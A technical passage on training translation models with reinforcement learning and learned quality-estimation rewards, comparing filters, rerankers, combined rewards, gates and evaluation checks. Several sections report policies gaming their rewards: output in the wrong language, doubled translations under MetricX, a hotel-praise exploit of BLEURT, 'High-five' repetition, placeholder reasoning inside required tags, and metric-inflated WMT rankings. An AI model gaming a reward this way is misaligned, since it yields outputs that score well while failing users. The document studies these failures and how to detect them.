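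Before training, Garcia-Estrada and colleagues checked whether the scores could rank six versions of a sentence, from the human translation through four increasingly damaged versions to nonsense. They used 50 sentences per language. A perfect ranking would give a correlation of −1 with the quality rank. CometKiwi's correlation was between −0.81 and −0.95 in 12 languages but only −0.12 in Tibetan, where LaBSE's was −0.89. This small check exposes a QE model that can't judge a language at all. But passing it doesn't guarantee that the model can rank a policy's own samples, which is much harder than telling a human translation from nonsense. CometKiwi's correlation was −0.94 in Arabic, yet GRPO barely improved the smaller model's Arabic translations.

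### Filter, reward or reranker

A QE model can also help choose the data before training or choose among finished translations after training. In 2023, Ramos and colleagues compared these two uses of COMET-QE with its use as a reward. As a filter, it scored existing translation pairs, and the policy trained only on the best ones. The best subsets had 500,000 of 4.5 million pairs for English–German and 300,000 of more than 40 million for English–French. As a reward, it scored the policy's outputs during PPO training. As a reranker, it picked the best of 100 translations the policy wrote for each source, without changing the policy.

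| Languages | Use of COMET-QE | BLEU | COMET | COMET-QE | BLEURT |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| English–German | none | 35.04 | 84.4 | 39.5 | 74.7 |
| English–German | filter | 35.45 | 85.5 | 42.0 | 75.9 |
| English–German | filter and reward | 35.96 | 86.7 | 44.7 | 75.9 |
| English–German | filter and reranker | 31.46 | 87.1 | 53.8 | 75.9 |
| English–French | none | 31.49 | 78.6 | 5.3 | 66.2 |
| English–French | filter | 35.62 | 80.5 | 13.5 | 68.1 |
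| English–French | filter and reward | 36.25 | 82.4 | 17.7 | 68.1 |
| English–French | filter and reranker | 29.99 | 82.8 | 39.1 | 66.2 |

The filter improved every score in both languages. The reward then raised BLEU slightly and COMET by one or two points but left BLEURT unchanged. Of the three learned scores, BLEURT is the least related to COMET-QE, so the reward's benefit is less certain than the filter's.

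Reranking raised the COMET-QE score far more than training did, but BLEU fell by about 4 points in German and 6 in French, and BLEURT stayed the same or fell. Ramos and colleagues suggest this may be overfitting. Even without training, picking the highest-scoring of 100 translations selects strongly for a high COMET-QE score, so it can favor outputs that COMET-QE overrates. Best-of-k fine-tuning on translations picked this way would also teach the policy to produce more of these outputs.

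Ramos and colleagues found that COMET-QE worked surprisingly well as a reward, matching rewards that need references. In German, however, training on BLEU raised the COMET-QE score to 45.0, slightly above the 44.7 from training on COMET-QE itself. If such different rewards lead to almost the same result, much of the gain may come from something the runs have in common, such as additional training on filtered data. A run with a constant or random reward would test this. Ramos and colleagues suggest that a QE reward could make training on untranslated text possible, but their best pipeline still depended on parallel data because its filter also scored human translations.

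The choice between using quality estimation as a reward and using it as a reranker can depend on compute time. On one GPU, reward training for English–German took 288 minutes, after which the policy translated 2,999 test sentences in 5 minutes. Reranking needed no training but took 183 minutes for the same sentences. Reward training therefore takes less total time once there are more than about 5,000 sentences to translate.

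### Collapse in longer runs

Translation quality can collapse when training without references runs too long, as it did for Tibetan. In the runs on 10,000 news sentences, Garcia-Estrada and colleagues' smaller model gained 2.5 points of chrF++ at its best checkpoint, but its score fell below 2 by the end. They explain that the 12 translations of each sentence came to have almost the same reward, so the standard deviation that GRPO divides by approached zero. Their program adds 0.0001 to the divisor to prevent extreme values, but if the standard deviation is 0.001, an output one standard deviation above the mean still gets an advantage of 0.91. Tiny differences in reward then cause large updates to the policy, and those differences may be mostly noise when the QE model can barely judge Tibetan.

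Garcia-Estrada and colleagues recommend checking the policy regularly on held-out text and keeping the best checkpoint. If the check uses chrF++, as their main evaluation does, it needs references. A developer with no translated training text may therefore still need a small translated set, or human raters, to know when to stop.

A policy trained for a different task collapsed into repeating one word. In *Generating Adversarial Texts for Machine Translation via GRPO*, Zogaj, Hütteneder and colleagues (2026) trained a language model to rewrite English sentences to make them harder to translate. Two systems translated each rewrite into Italian, CometKiwi scored the translations, and the reward rose as the score fell. After 2,000 steps, the rewrites were still varied and readable. After 3,000, the policy rewrote a sentence about Guinness losing its cool as "High-five" seven times in a row, although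 the reward also had terms for length, meaning and grammar. By step 3,500, the most common word pair in the rewrites was "high high", which appeared 1,965 times, compared with 29 times for the most common pair in the original texts.

CometKiwi's low scores for the translations of "High-five" may have been accurate, so this collapse isn't evidence of a flaw in its scoring. The policy had learned a way to earn a high reward whatever the input was, much like the hotel text that exploited BLEURT. The earlier checkpoint's rewrites, by contrast, did lead to worse translations. Ten native German speakers rated the German translations of these rewrites at 41.3 out of 100 on average, compared with 56.5 for translations of the original sentences.

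Zogaj and colleagues chose that checkpoint partly by counting the most frequent word pairs. The count needs no references, so a developer can also run it while training a translation model on a QE reward. It would reveal a policy that gives many sources the same output, but not one that mistranslates each source differently.

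## Combining scores and checks into one reward

Adding a second score improves a reward only if the two scores are wrong about different outputs. COMET would add little protection to COMET-QE because both overrate translations in the wrong language. BLEU would add more. In the German example, BLEU overrates the reversed translation (B) but not the copied source (D), while the invented QE scores overrate D but not B.

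A developer can add the two scores and compute GRPO advantages from the sum, or compute advantages for each score and then add those:

| Output | BLEU | QE score (invented) | Advantage from the summed scores | Sum of the separate advantages |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| A: near-synonym | 0.592 | 0.86 | +1.41 | +1.70 |
| B: reversed meaning | 0.592 | 0.55 | +0.07 | −0.79 |
| C: correct paraphrase | 0.273 | 0.84 | −0.06 | +0.25 |
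| D: copied source | 0 | 0.80 | −1.42 | −1.17 |

With the summed scores, A is clearly the best output and D the worst, but the reversed translation (B) ranks just above the correct paraphrase (C). This happens because the BLEU scores vary more within this group, with a standard deviation of 0.247 compared with 0.125 for the QE scores. BLEU therefore has about twice as much influence on the sum, although both scores have the same weight. Computing the advantages separately for each score gives the two equal influence, and C then gets a positive advantage and B a negative one.

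### Scale and weights in a sum

*Decomposer* (2026), a paper on converting written music into programs, also notes that a reward with high variance can dominate the advantage even if the other rewards have substantial weights. To address this, *GDPO* (2026) proposes calculating the advantage separately for each reward, then rescaling the results over the whole training batch so that advantages don't grow with the number of rewards.

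The separate calculation also keeps a distinction that GRPO loses when it normalizes the plain sum. Suppose a group has two outputs, and two pass/fail checks award one point each. With the plain sum, the better output's advantage is +1 whether it passes one more check than the other or two more, because the standard deviation GRPO divides by doubles along with the difference in reward. With the separate calculation, the advantages add up to +1 in the first case and +2 in the second. The survey *Reinforcement Learning for LLM Post-Training* (2024) calls this loss reward collapse.

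Developers may not always want BLEU and QE to have equal influence. If all the outputs in a group are about equally good, their QE scores may differ only by noise. Normalising the scores separately enlarges that noise until it affects the reward as much as a real difference in BLEU, while a plain sum leaves it small.

Averaging scores causes the same scale problems as adding them. An average is a sum divided by a constant, and GRPO ignores constant factors, so both give the same advantages. Under minimum risk training, which Yan and colleagues used when they averaged BLEURT with COMET, halving the reward also halves the update. Chang and colleagues standardised BLEU and a reward model's score before averaging them. This is closer to the separate calculation, but they used statistics from all their examples instead of one group.

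Weights fitted to human ratings, rather than guessed, can still fail on new data. Zhang and colleagues fitted a weighted sum of metrics to WMT ratings from 2021 to 2024 and tested it on 2025 translations. Its accuracy on translations of the same source was at best 0.507, compared with 0.562 for COMET-22 alone. They warn that a program that combines metrics receives only the scores, not the text, so it can learn to rely on a metric's quirks, such as a tendency to overrate literal wording in transcripts of speech.

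### BLEU, CometKiwi and their sum under one algorithm

In *MT-R1-Zero*, Feng, Cao and colleagues (2025) used GRPO to train Qwen2.5 models on 13,130 examples of Chinese–English translation, changing only the reward between runs. The policy must write its reasoning and then a translation, each between its own pair of tags. An output in the wrong format gets a reward of −3, while one in the right format gets 1 plus a quality score. The quality score is BLEU on a scale of 0 to 1, a 2023 version of CometKiwi, or the sum of the two.

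The mixed reward combines BLEU, which compares the translation with a reference, and CometKiwi, a learned score that uses only the source and the translation. Liu and colleagues later described the reward in this work as reference-based, which is true of BLEU but not of CometKiwi. Feng and colleagues used CometKiwi as the learned reward in the main comparison, but they did use COMET-22, which needs a reference, in a separate run on several languages.

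These are the results for the model with 7 billion parameters:

| Reward | Chinese–English: BLEU | CometKiwi | xCOMET | English–Chinese: BLEU | CometKiwi | xCOMET |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| None (starting model) | 18.23 | 68.27 | 84.99 | 31.14 | 63.38 | 69.83 |
| BLEU | 23.56 | 65.35 | 82.12 | 40.11 | 64.57 | 70.21 |
| CometKiwi | 16.62 | 71.66 | 86.07 | 23.07 | 72.07 | 79.37 |
| BLEU + CometKiwi | 23.98 | 70.81 | 86.17 | 40.97 | 69.43 | 76.36 |

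Training on the sum of BLEU and CometKiwi produced a higher BLEU than training on BLEU alone in both directions, and the same happened with the 3-billion-parameter model. The differences are too small to prove an advantage, but adding CometKiwi clearly didn't lower BLEU. CometKiwi may have helped by distinguishing between outputs with similar BLEU scores.

The mixed reward kept all of the improvement in BLEU but only about 70% to 75% of the CometKiwi gain from training on CometKiwi alone. This would be expected if BLEU varied more within each group, but Feng and colleagues don't report how much the scores varied, so this explanation is a guess.

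They also tested the models on Japanese, German and document-length translation, none of which was in the training data. The average xCOMET score was 76.6 after training with BLEU as the reward, 82.4 with CometKiwi and 82.0 with the sum of the two. Qwen's own chat model of the same size scored 78.5. The mixed reward seems to avoid most of the harm that BLEU alone did in these tests, but xCOMET is related to CometKiwi, so it may give high scores to the same kinds of translation.

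The format rule is a gate, a check that an output must pass before its quality score counts. It checks only for the tags, so a policy can pass it without writing useful reasoning between them. When Feng and colleagues trained LLaMA and Tower models with the same rule, the models often put placeholder text between the tags. Little was lost in this case, because Qwen models trained without the reasoning step translated about as well.

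### What happens when MetricX is the only reward

Liu and colleagues wanted to train a model to translate into languages with few reference translations, so they could not use BLEU as a second score. They first trained LLaMAX3-8B, a language model for translating among about 100 languages, using MetricX-24 without a reference as the reward. The share of outputs in the wrong language rose from 7.67% to 92.43%.

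MetricX can give a good score to an output that is in the wrong language or adds content. In one example, the policy was supposed to translate an English sentence about safety in gymnastics into Chinese. On a scale from −25 to 0, where 0 is best, MetricX gave −2.36 to a Korean translation, −3.08 to an English paraphrase, and −2.05 to a Chinese version with an added clause about athletes concentrating on training without worrying about safety. A major error should lower the score by 5 points, but all three outputs lost less than that.

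A much smaller model, Qwen2.5-0.5B-Instruct, learned a different exploit. It wrote its translation, then a label meaning "Chinese translation:", and then the translation again. This output scored −2.91. Liu and colleagues think that MetricX, as a hybrid metric, treated the second copy as a reference, which the first copy matched perfectly. After training on MetricX alone, the small model did this in every output, but the two 8-billion-parameter models never did.

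Juraska and colleagues found that MetricX-24 almost always penalises a doubled translation when the input includes a real reference. Leaving the reference out removes that protection and lets the policy's own copy take the reference's place. A QE model trained only on inputs without references should not have this weakness.

### A language gate and a word-alignment score

Liu and colleagues' remedy, called WALAR, adds a language check and a word-alignment score. The language check uses a program that recognises more than 1,600 languages. The alignment score measures how many words in the source and the output correspond.

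To find the corresponding words, a multilingual network turns each word into a vector that depends on its context. Two words form a pair if their similarity is above a threshold in both directions, from source to output and from output to source. With a pairs, m source words and n output words, precision is a/n, recall is a/m, and F1 simplifies to

F1 = 2a / (m + n).

If a 20-word source has a 20-word translation with 16 pairs, the F1 is 32/40 = 0.80. Adding ten unsupported words to the translation leaves the 16 pairs unchanged but lowers F1 to 32/50 = 0.64. Leaving out part of the source also lowers F1, because there are fewer pairs.

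Alignment has a weakness of its own. A source word copied into the output matches itself very well, so the score can encourage the policy to mix languages, and the language detector often misses a few foreign words in an otherwise correct sentence. Liu and colleagues therefore added another program that finds such passages and masks them. If y′ is the output after masking, the full reward is

r(x, y) = −25 if the output is in the wrong language,

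r(x, y) = QE(x, y) + 20 · F1(x, y′) otherwise.

If MetricX gives the good translation in the example −3.0 and the over-translation −2.05, the over-translation ranks higher by 0.95 points under MetricX alone. The full reward reverses the order, giving the good translation −3.0 + 20 · 0.80 = 13.0 and the over-translation −2.05 + 20 · 0.64 = 10.75. A copied source gets −25, whatever its MetricX score.

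The three components catch different faults, but only MetricX checks meaning. The reversal in the German example changes at most one word pair, so detecting it still depends on MetricX alone.

### Results of the combined reward

Liu and colleagues added the components one at a time. The spBLEU and xCOMET figures below are averages for translation out of the test languages. spBLEU is BLEU computed on the word pieces produced by a shared multilingual tokeniser. Outputs in the wrong language receive the lowest possible xCOMET score.

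| Reward | spBLEU | xCOMET | Wrong language | Average length, tokens |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| None (starting model) | 15.73 | 65.73 | 7.67% | 83.0 |
| MetricX | 1.47 | 0.01 | 92.43% | 40.0 |
| MetricX and language check | 12.38 | 70.84 | 3.96% | 79.1 |
| MetricX, language check and alignment | 18.11 | 70.25 | 4.44% | 65.2 |
| Human references | – | – | 0% | 62.0 |

The language check fixed the wrong-language output but left spBLEU below the starting model's. Liu and colleagues attribute this to over-translation. The average lengths only partly support that explanation, since the starting model's outputs were slightly longer and had a higher spBLEU. Adding the alignment score brought the outputs close to the references in length and raised spBLEU by almost 6 points.

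Liu and colleagues describe the full reward as the best on both spBLEU and xCOMET, but in their figures xCOMET is slightly higher without the alignment score. xCOMET, like MetricX, may not penalise additions enough. Alternatively, the alignment score may favour literal translations, which share more n-grams with the references without being better. A human comparison of the rewards with and without the alignment score would help to decide between these explanations, but the human evaluation compared the full reward only with the starting model.

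In that evaluation, native speakers preferred the trained model's Azerbaijani–Portuguese translations 42% of the time, rated 34% as ties, and preferred the starting model's translations in the remaining 24%. For English–Kannada, the figures were 51%, 39% and 10%. The average score given by Gemini 3 Flash, which judged the translations with access to references, rose from 57.25 to 67.03 out of 100 over more than 1,400 language directions. The combination therefore improved the translations, though the alignment score's contribution is less certain.

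Much of the benefit doesn't depend on GRPO. Liu and colleagues also used the combined reward to pick the best of 32 translations of each sentence, then trained the starting model on the selected translations. Averaged over all directions, spBLEU rose from 17.27 to 18.82 with this single round of selection and to 19.49 with GRPO.

They chose the weight of 20 by training with six different values:

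| Alignment weight | spBLEU | MetricX | xCOMET |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 12.88 | −4.38 | 73.58 |
| 5 | 18.32 | −4.82 | 73.99 |
| 10 | 19.21 | −5.17 | 73.44 |
| 15 | 19.55 | −5.15 | 72.85 |
| 20 | 19.71 | −5.27 | 72.53 |
| 25 | 16.66 | −5.35 | 71.09 |

A weight of 5 gives most of the gain in spBLEU and the best xCOMET score. Between 5 and 20, spBLEU improves slowly while both learned scores get worse, and at 25 spBLEU drops by 3 points. Liu and colleagues chose the weight by spBLEU because training had optimised a learned metric directly and could have inflated the learned scores. A more cautious developer might choose 10, which lowers spBLEU by half a point but is further from the drop at 25.

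This choice needed references, although the training text had none. Liu and colleagues also used references to select language directions in which the starting model's spBLEU was between 1 and 20. Training on all directions worked nearly as well, with an spBLEU of 17.75 compared with 18.11. The alignment weight is harder to choose without references, and for a language with no translations at all, it would have to come from other languages.

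### What the policy can trade

When a reward adds scores, the policy can offset a loss on one with a gain on another, and the weights determine how large that gain must be. In WALAR, an increase of 0.25 in F1 adds 5 points, the same size as a major error on MetricX's scale. For a 20-word source and a 20-word translation, this increase requires five more word pairs. A very literal translation with a major error could therefore receive the same reward as a freer one without it. With a weight of 5, the same five pairs would add only 1.25 points, but the over-translation in the worked example would still win, by 1.15 to 1.0.

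A gate prevents this exchange. An output in the right language gets at least −25, even with the worst MetricX score and no aligned words, so an output in the wrong language can never beat it. The developer doesn't have to choose a weight for the language check. But the gate treats an output that narrowly fails the same as one that fails completely, and its accuracy depends on the language detector. If the detector confuses two closely related languages, the policy receives the full penalty for correct translations.

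In GRPO, gates have the side effect of shrinking the differences in advantage between outputs that pass. If a group contains the good translation at 13.0, the over-translation at 10.75 and a copied source at −25, the advantages are +0.77, +0.64 and −1.41. The copy lowers the mean and increases the standard deviation so much that GRPO reinforces the over-translation almost as strongly as the good translation. Without the copy, their advantages would be −1 and +1 respectively. GRPO can learn little about quality from a group until most of its outputs pass the gate. Feng and colleagues' penalty of −3 for a wrong format has the same effect, and they intended the policy to learn the format first.

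The policy learns nothing from a group in which every output fails. LLaMAX3-8B already wrote in the right language more than 92% of the time, so such groups would have been rare. A policy that always copies its source text would need supervised training first.

Averaging scores reduces the effect of a faulty score but doesn't eliminate it. With two equally weighted scores, an output that one of them overrates by 0.4 still gains 0.2, which may be enough to rank it first in a group of outputs with similar scores. Averaging is most useful when each score makes many small, unrelated errors. A gate is safer for a fault that one score rewards heavily and that a program can detect, such as output in the wrong language.

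### Five rewards in TranslateGemma

Google used addition without a gate for TranslateGemma, its family of open translation models. According to *TranslateGemma Technical Report*, the reinforcement learning stage combined five rewards:

| Reward | What it scores | Scaling |
|---|---|---|
| MetricX-24, run without a reference | translation quality | 5 minus the predicted error score |
| AutoMQM, a language model fine-tuned on MQM ratings | individual errors | usual MQM weights |
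| chrF | characters shared with a reference | doubled |
| Naturalness judge | passages that a native speaker wouldn't write | not given |
| General reward model | reasoning, instruction following and other skills | not given |

AutoMQM and the naturalness judge mark particular passages and supply the token-level advantages. Token-level rewards can't easily penalise omissions, but omissions can still lower the MetricX score of the whole translation. Ramos and colleagues had found no benefit from token rewards with the usual MQM weights, though they used those rewards on their own.

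Google doubled chrF to bring it to about the same scale as the other rewards, but MetricX probably still has far more influence. If chrF runs from 0 to 1, as the factor of two suggests, one minor error on MetricX's scale changes the reward as much as half of chrF's range does. Translations of the same sentence seldom differ that much in chrF.

The references for chrF also depend on MetricX. Gemini 2.5 Flash generated 128 translations of each source, and MetricX-24, again without a reference, selected the best. If MetricX overrates a certain style, the references will tend to have that style, and chrF will reward it too. chrF should still discourage copying the source, because Google also filtered the references for formatting problems and faulty translations. The naturalness judge is a prompted version of the model that training started from, so it may rate its own habits of phrasing as natural.

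The training procedure normalises the combined advantages by their spread across the whole batch, rather than within each group. This should keep tiny differences between outputs from causing large updates.

*TranslateGemma Technical Report* gives results only for all five rewards together, after a supervised stage. In the human evaluation of the largest model, the MQM error score fell from 4.7 to 3.1 for English–Marathi but barely changed for English–German, from 2.2 to 2.3. Without runs that leave out one reward at a time, we can't tell which rewards produced the gains or the losses. The five rewards also left room for improvement, since Liu and colleagues raised the smallest TranslateGemma model's average spBLEU from 16.01 to 16.97 by training it further with WALAR.

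### Scoring the outputs of a group together

All of these rewards score each output by itself, and GRPO then compares the scores. In *GRRM*, Yang, Cheng and colleagues (2026) instead give a language model the source and all the outputs in a group at once. The model, also called GRRM, compares the outputs in writing, ranks them and gives each one a score.

Language models acting as judges give too many top marks. When scoring one translation at a time, DeepSeek-R1 gave the maximum to between 19% and 47% of translations, depending on the test set. When given the whole group at once, it did so for 3% to 13%. GRPO can't learn from differences in quality between outputs that get the same top mark.

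Yang and colleagues built GRRM from a 7-billion-parameter Qwen2.5 model. They trained it on groups of two to four Chinese–English translations that Gemini 2.5 Pro had ranked, first with supervised learning and then with reinforcement learning. The reinforcement learning stage rewarded the model for each pair it ordered correctly and for getting the distances between scores right.

GRRM ranks translations with a reported average accuracy of 64.4%, compared with 60.2% for the largest CometKiwi model. The lead comes from a set of hard sentences containing idioms, slang and specialist terms, where GRRM reached 73.9% and CometKiwi 46.7%. The task there was to distinguish an expert's translation from a weaker model's best attempt, and the expert's was always assumed to be better. On the five test sets with human ratings, CometKiwi averages 62.8% and GRRM 62.5%. Group scoring seems to help more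 with difficult sentences than with ordinary ones.

Yang and colleagues then trained the same translation model with different rewards. The table shows scores out of 100 from a language model judge that was given reference translations. The last column shows scores on the set of hard sentences.

| Reward | Chinese–English | English–Chinese | English into seven other languages | Hard English–Chinese |
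|---|---|---|---|---|
| None (supervised training only) | 85.5 | 76.8 | 65.7 | 74.3 |
| BLEURT | 88.2 | 85.5 | 82.0 | 81.9 |
| CometKiwi | 88.8 | 84.5 | 75.4 | 79.4 |
| Bradley–Terry reward model | 88.9 | 77.0 | 64.9 | 66.9 |
| Language model scoring one output at a time | 89.0 | 45.5 | 8.2 | 46.4 |
| GRRM | 89.9 | 87.9 | 83.9 | 84.4 |

The Bradley–Terry model and the one-at-a-time judge, trained on the same Chinese–English data as GRRM, both led the policy to write English when it should have written another language. GRRM prevented this without a separate language check, probably because an English output stands out when the other outputs in the group are in German. BLEURT also avoided it, presumably because its reference is in the target language, and came close to GRRM on ordinary text.

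GRRM's lead over BLEURT is less certain than it appears in the table. GRRM learned from one language model's rankings and another language model judged the results, so the two language models may share preferences. The GRRM-trained policy had the lowest BLEURT score of the five trained policies for Chinese–English. The training comparison also used a smaller CometKiwi model than the ranking test did.

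GRRM takes more compute to run than CometKiwi because it generates a written comparison, though one comparison covers the whole group. Its accuracy may also drop for groups larger than those it was trained on, so Yang and colleagues sampled only four translations per sentence.

GRRM's scores also have no fixed meaning outside the group. If all four outputs are bad, the least bad one can still get a high score, so Yang and colleagues suggest adding an absolute quality requirement, such as a language gate. If a policy wrote four English outputs when it should have written German, GRRM alone would reinforce the best of them. With the gate, all four would get the same reward of −25, so the policy would not change.

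## Measuring the trained model with scores it was not trained on

If a policy's CometKiwi score rises after training on CometKiwi, the training algorithm works, but the translations may be no better. In a run with BLEURT as the reward, BLEURT rose while the policy learned to praise a hotel. A rise in a related metric is also weak evidence of better translations. Most learned metrics were trained on the same WMT ratings and use similar multilingual encoders, so they tend to overrate the same outputs. This may be why COMET rose while BLEURT collapsed in a run with COMET-QE as the reward.

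*Adding Chocolate to Mint* (Pombal, Guerreiro and colleagues, 2025) calls this problem metric interference, which occurs when a metric scores outputs it has already influenced. The influence is direct if the metric is used to choose among finished outputs, and indirect if it is used to change the policy's weights, either by selecting training data or by serving as the reward. Pombal and colleagues expect direct interference to do more harm. They tested data selection and choosing among outputs, and left preference training for later work.

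### How far interference distorts scores

Pombal and colleagues tested data selection by training a small Gemma language model on 80,000 translation pairs from a pool of 10 million, chosen either at random or for having the highest scores on a QE metric. They tested minimum Bayes risk (MBR) decoding by generating 20 translations of each sentence with Tower-v2-7B, a translation model, and using a metric to pick the one most similar on average to the whole set. The table shows how much each score changed for English–Chinese, compared with random data and the model's ordinary output, respectively.

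| Use of the metric | BLEU | COMET | BLEURT | CometKiwi | xCOMET |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| CometKiwi selects data | +4.46 | +2.50 | +3.02 | +5.20 | +4.16 |
| xCOMET selects data | +2.46 | +0.73 | −0.66 | +0.75 | +5.08 |
| MetricX selects data | +1.37 | +1.96 | +2.16 | +4.29 | +4.66 |
| COMET picks outputs | −4.25 | +1.16 | −0.34 | +0.72 | +0.68 |
| BLEURT picks outputs | −5.32 | −0.16 | +1.44 | +0.42 | +0.34 |
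| BLEU picks outputs | −0.12 | −0.05 | −0.10 | −0.15 | −0.45 |

Nearly all the scores are higher for selected data than for random data, but they differ on which selection is best. CometKiwi and xCOMET are each highest for the data they were used to select. BLEU, which was not used in any of the selections, is highest for CometKiwi's data. When COMET or BLEURT was used to pick the outputs, CometKiwi and xCOMET rose slightly while BLEU fell by 4 to 5 points, so these averages can't show whether the translations improved.

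The scores of individual translations show the distortion more clearly. When Pombal and colleagues compared Tower's 70-billion-parameter version with the 7-billion one, COMET and chrF agreed on whether the score rose or fell for more than 70% of the translations. When they compared translations selected with COMET with ordinary output, agreement fell to about 63%, and in most of the disagreements COMET rose while chrF fell. Translations whose chrF did not change gained almost 2 COMET points on average. When ordinary systems differ by that much, people prefer the higher-scoring one about 95% of the time. Selecting translations with BLEURT distorted COMET scores in the same way, but less. COMET scores also diverged from human ratings in WMT's 2024 data.

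Language models used as judges have the same problem. In Chinese–English translation, selecting outputs with the judge Prometheus 2 raised their average Prometheus 2 score from 3.54 to 4.06 but lowered COMET by 0.8 points and chrF by 2.8.

### Correcting the score

Pombal and colleagues propose a correction called MintAdjust, which trains a random forest to predict a translation's COMET score from its scores on other metrics. The training data includes only translations chosen without COMET. For a system that did use COMET, the prediction replaces the real COMET score. The method needs no human ratings.

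They tested it on Tower-v2, using COMET to choose its outputs. Automatic metrics had ranked this system first in every language pair at WMT 2024, but human evaluators had not. The table shows soft pairwise accuracy for comparisons between Tower and the other systems, averaged over 11 language pairs. The last column covers only comparisons with GPT-4, Claude 3.5 Sonnet and Gemini 1.5 Pro.

| Score | All systems | Three strong systems |
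|---|---|---|
| COMET, which picked the outputs | 0.828 | 0.678 |
| MetricX | 0.822 | 0.652 |
| xCOMET | 0.820 | 0.648 |
| CometKiwi | 0.822 | 0.648 |
| chrF | 0.596 | 0.456 |
| MintAdjust | 0.828 | 0.685 |

The correction makes almost no difference overall and only a small one against strong systems. Changing its input metrics mattered more. With only reference-based metrics, its accuracy over all systems rose to 0.851, or 0.866 when the forest learned from other teams' translations instead of Tower's. But a simple average of the same metrics, rescaled for each translation, reached 0.846. Much of the benefit therefore comes from combining metrics, which doesn't require the correction.

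Switching from COMET to another learned metric didn't help. Switching to chrF was much worse, even though chrF had no influence on Tower's outputs, so a score can be independent of the model and still be inaccurate. Translations selected with COMET tend to share fewer characters with the reference, which lowers their chrF scores even when the translations are good. A disagreement between learned and character-overlap metrics is a reason to read the outputs, but it doesn't show which type of metric is right.

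### Automatic and human rankings at WMT

The 2025 WMT campaign shows what can happen when a system's rewards resemble the scores that rank it. Kocmi, Artemova and colleagues (2025), in *Findings of the WMT25 General Machine Translation Shared Task*, report that one entry, Shy-hunyuan-MT, came first by automatic scores in 15 of the 16 language pairs that people also rated. In the human ranking, it was among the joint winners in only two, English–Italian and English–Korean. These are some of its results, with human ratings from 0 to 100:

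| From English into | Automatic rank | Human rank | Its rating | Best machine rating |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Italian | 1 | 1–4 | 78.7 | 79.4 |
| Czech | 1 | 2 | 87.1 | 88.7 |
| Estonian | 1 | 5–6 | 70.3 | 78.8 |
| Icelandic | 1 | 5 | 63.2 | 77.6 |
| Japanese | 1 | 8–12 | 79.9 | 85.8 |
| Egyptian Arabic | 1 | 11–16 | 3.2 | 77.0 |

The system's developers had trained it with GRPO, using rewards from xCOMET-XXL and the language model judge GEMBA. For most languages, WMT's automatic ranking combined MetricX-24, CometKiwi, a smaller xCOMET, and GEMBA run with two other language models. Kocmi and colleagues suggest that this overlap explains the difference between the rankings, and they see similar shifts for other systems, at least some of which used metrics in training or reranking. They did not test this explanation by training the system without those rewards. The Arabic result may have another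 cause, since several entries with good automatic ranks also got ratings below 4. Perhaps their translations were in standard Arabic instead of the Egyptian dialect, and the metrics didn't count this as an error.

Training on learned scores had inflated Shy-hunyuan-MT's automatic rank, but it was still the best system in its size class (up to 20 billion parameters, with open weights) for 10 language pairs.

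Bhojpuri was the exception in the automatic ranking. The organisers did not trust learned metrics for this language and used only chrF++, which placed Shy-hunyuan-MT second to last among the 18 machine systems that people rated. Human raters gave it 1.7 out of 100, the lowest rating. The organisers also used only chrF++ for Maasai. It ranked Shy-hunyuan-MT first, while the raters placed the system sixth, but no system scored as high as 10 out of 100 in Maasai, so that ranking is not very informative.

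*Preliminary Ranking of WMT25 General Machine Translation Systems* warned that its scores might favour systems that rerank their outputs with a metric. For 2026, the WMT organisers stopped using automatic scores to decide which systems people would judge. Kocmi (2026), in *WMT26 General MT shared task*, announced that people would evaluate every system, though WMT could still remove obviously bad outliers.

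Overlap scores did unusually well in the 2026 comparison of metrics. *Hy-MT3* (2026), a report by Tencent's Hunyuan team, reproduces the official figures for eight translation directions. The soft pairwise accuracy was 0.890 for chrF and 0.885 for spBLEU, compared with 0.862 for COMET-22, 0.822 for xCOMET-XXL and 0.724 for CometKiwi. The best language model judge reached 0.924. Interference could explain why chrF ranked above the learned metrics if more teams now train on learned metrics or rerank with them, since this would lower the accuracy of those metrics and leave chrF's unchanged. Different languages or test material could also explain the order.

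### What to check at each checkpoint

A developer can plot the reward at every saved checkpoint next to a score from another family, computing both on text that the policy wasn't trained on. The other score could be chrF or BLEU on a small set with reference translations if the reward is a QE model, or a QE score if the reward is BLEU. The plot is most informative when the two curves diverge. If the developer then uses chrF to choose the checkpoint, the final evaluation needs another test set and preferably another measure.

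Three measures do not require a model of quality: the ratio of output length to source length, the share of outputs in the wrong language, and the frequency of the most common output or word pair. Each should be compared with its value before training, because the tools used to compute them make mistakes. Kocmi and colleagues flagged a system if a language detector found the wrong language in more than 10% of its outputs. This rule flagged 13 systems for Serbian in Latin script, largely because the detector confuses Serbian with Croatian and Bosnian. The detector identified the same text correctly in Cyrillic script.

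The language count is useful even if the QE model seems to penalise copying. In a test by Kocmi and colleagues, a large version of CometKiwi gave copied sources an average score of 0.23 and human translations 0.55, so a full copy would earn much less reward. But a text with its first quarter copied and the rest translated still scored 0.46, so a policy could drift towards such mixtures without losing much reward.

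A person should also read some of the outputs. Random sampling is a slow way to find rare faults, because it takes about 300 outputs to have a 95% chance of seeing a fault that occurs in 1% of them (1 − 0.99³⁰⁰ = 0.951). A fault that raises the reward will show up much sooner among the outputs with the highest reward. Outputs on which the metrics disagree are also worth reading. Kocmi and colleagues ranked the systems' translations of each paragraph by each metric and divided the rankings into tenths. In 24% of about 370,000 cases, two metrics placed the same translation at least six tenths apart.

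### How many human comparisons

The final check is a blind comparison, in which raters see outputs from the old and new policies side by side, in random order and without labels. If the new policy wins a share p of n comparisons, the 95% margin of error is about

1.96 · √(p(1 − p)/n).

With 120 comparisons and p near 0.5, the 95% margin of error is 1.96 · √(0.25/120) = 0.089, or about 9 percentage points. A result of 52.5%, like one annotator's in the BLEUBERI study, then has a confidence interval of about 44% to 61%.

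| Comparisons | Margin near 50% |
|---|---|
| 120 | ±8.9 points |
| 400 | ±4.9 points |
| 1,000 | ±3.1 points |
| 2,400 | ±2.0 points |

A developer needs about 780 comparisons to have an 80% chance of detecting a true 55% preference for the new policy. Ties make this harder. If a third of 120 comparisons are ties, only 80 have a winner, and the margin of error for those is 11 percentage points. It's therefore better to report wins, ties and losses separately.

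A second rater for each pair reduces noise but doesn't double the sample, because both raters judge the same outputs. The noise can be large. In *Hy-MT3*, ten professional annotators scored 651 translations between English and Chinese, and their scores for the same translation had an average standard deviation of 15.6 points out of 100. When two translations of a source were compared, an annotator's scores agreed with the expert-revised average on which was better only 54.7% of the time.

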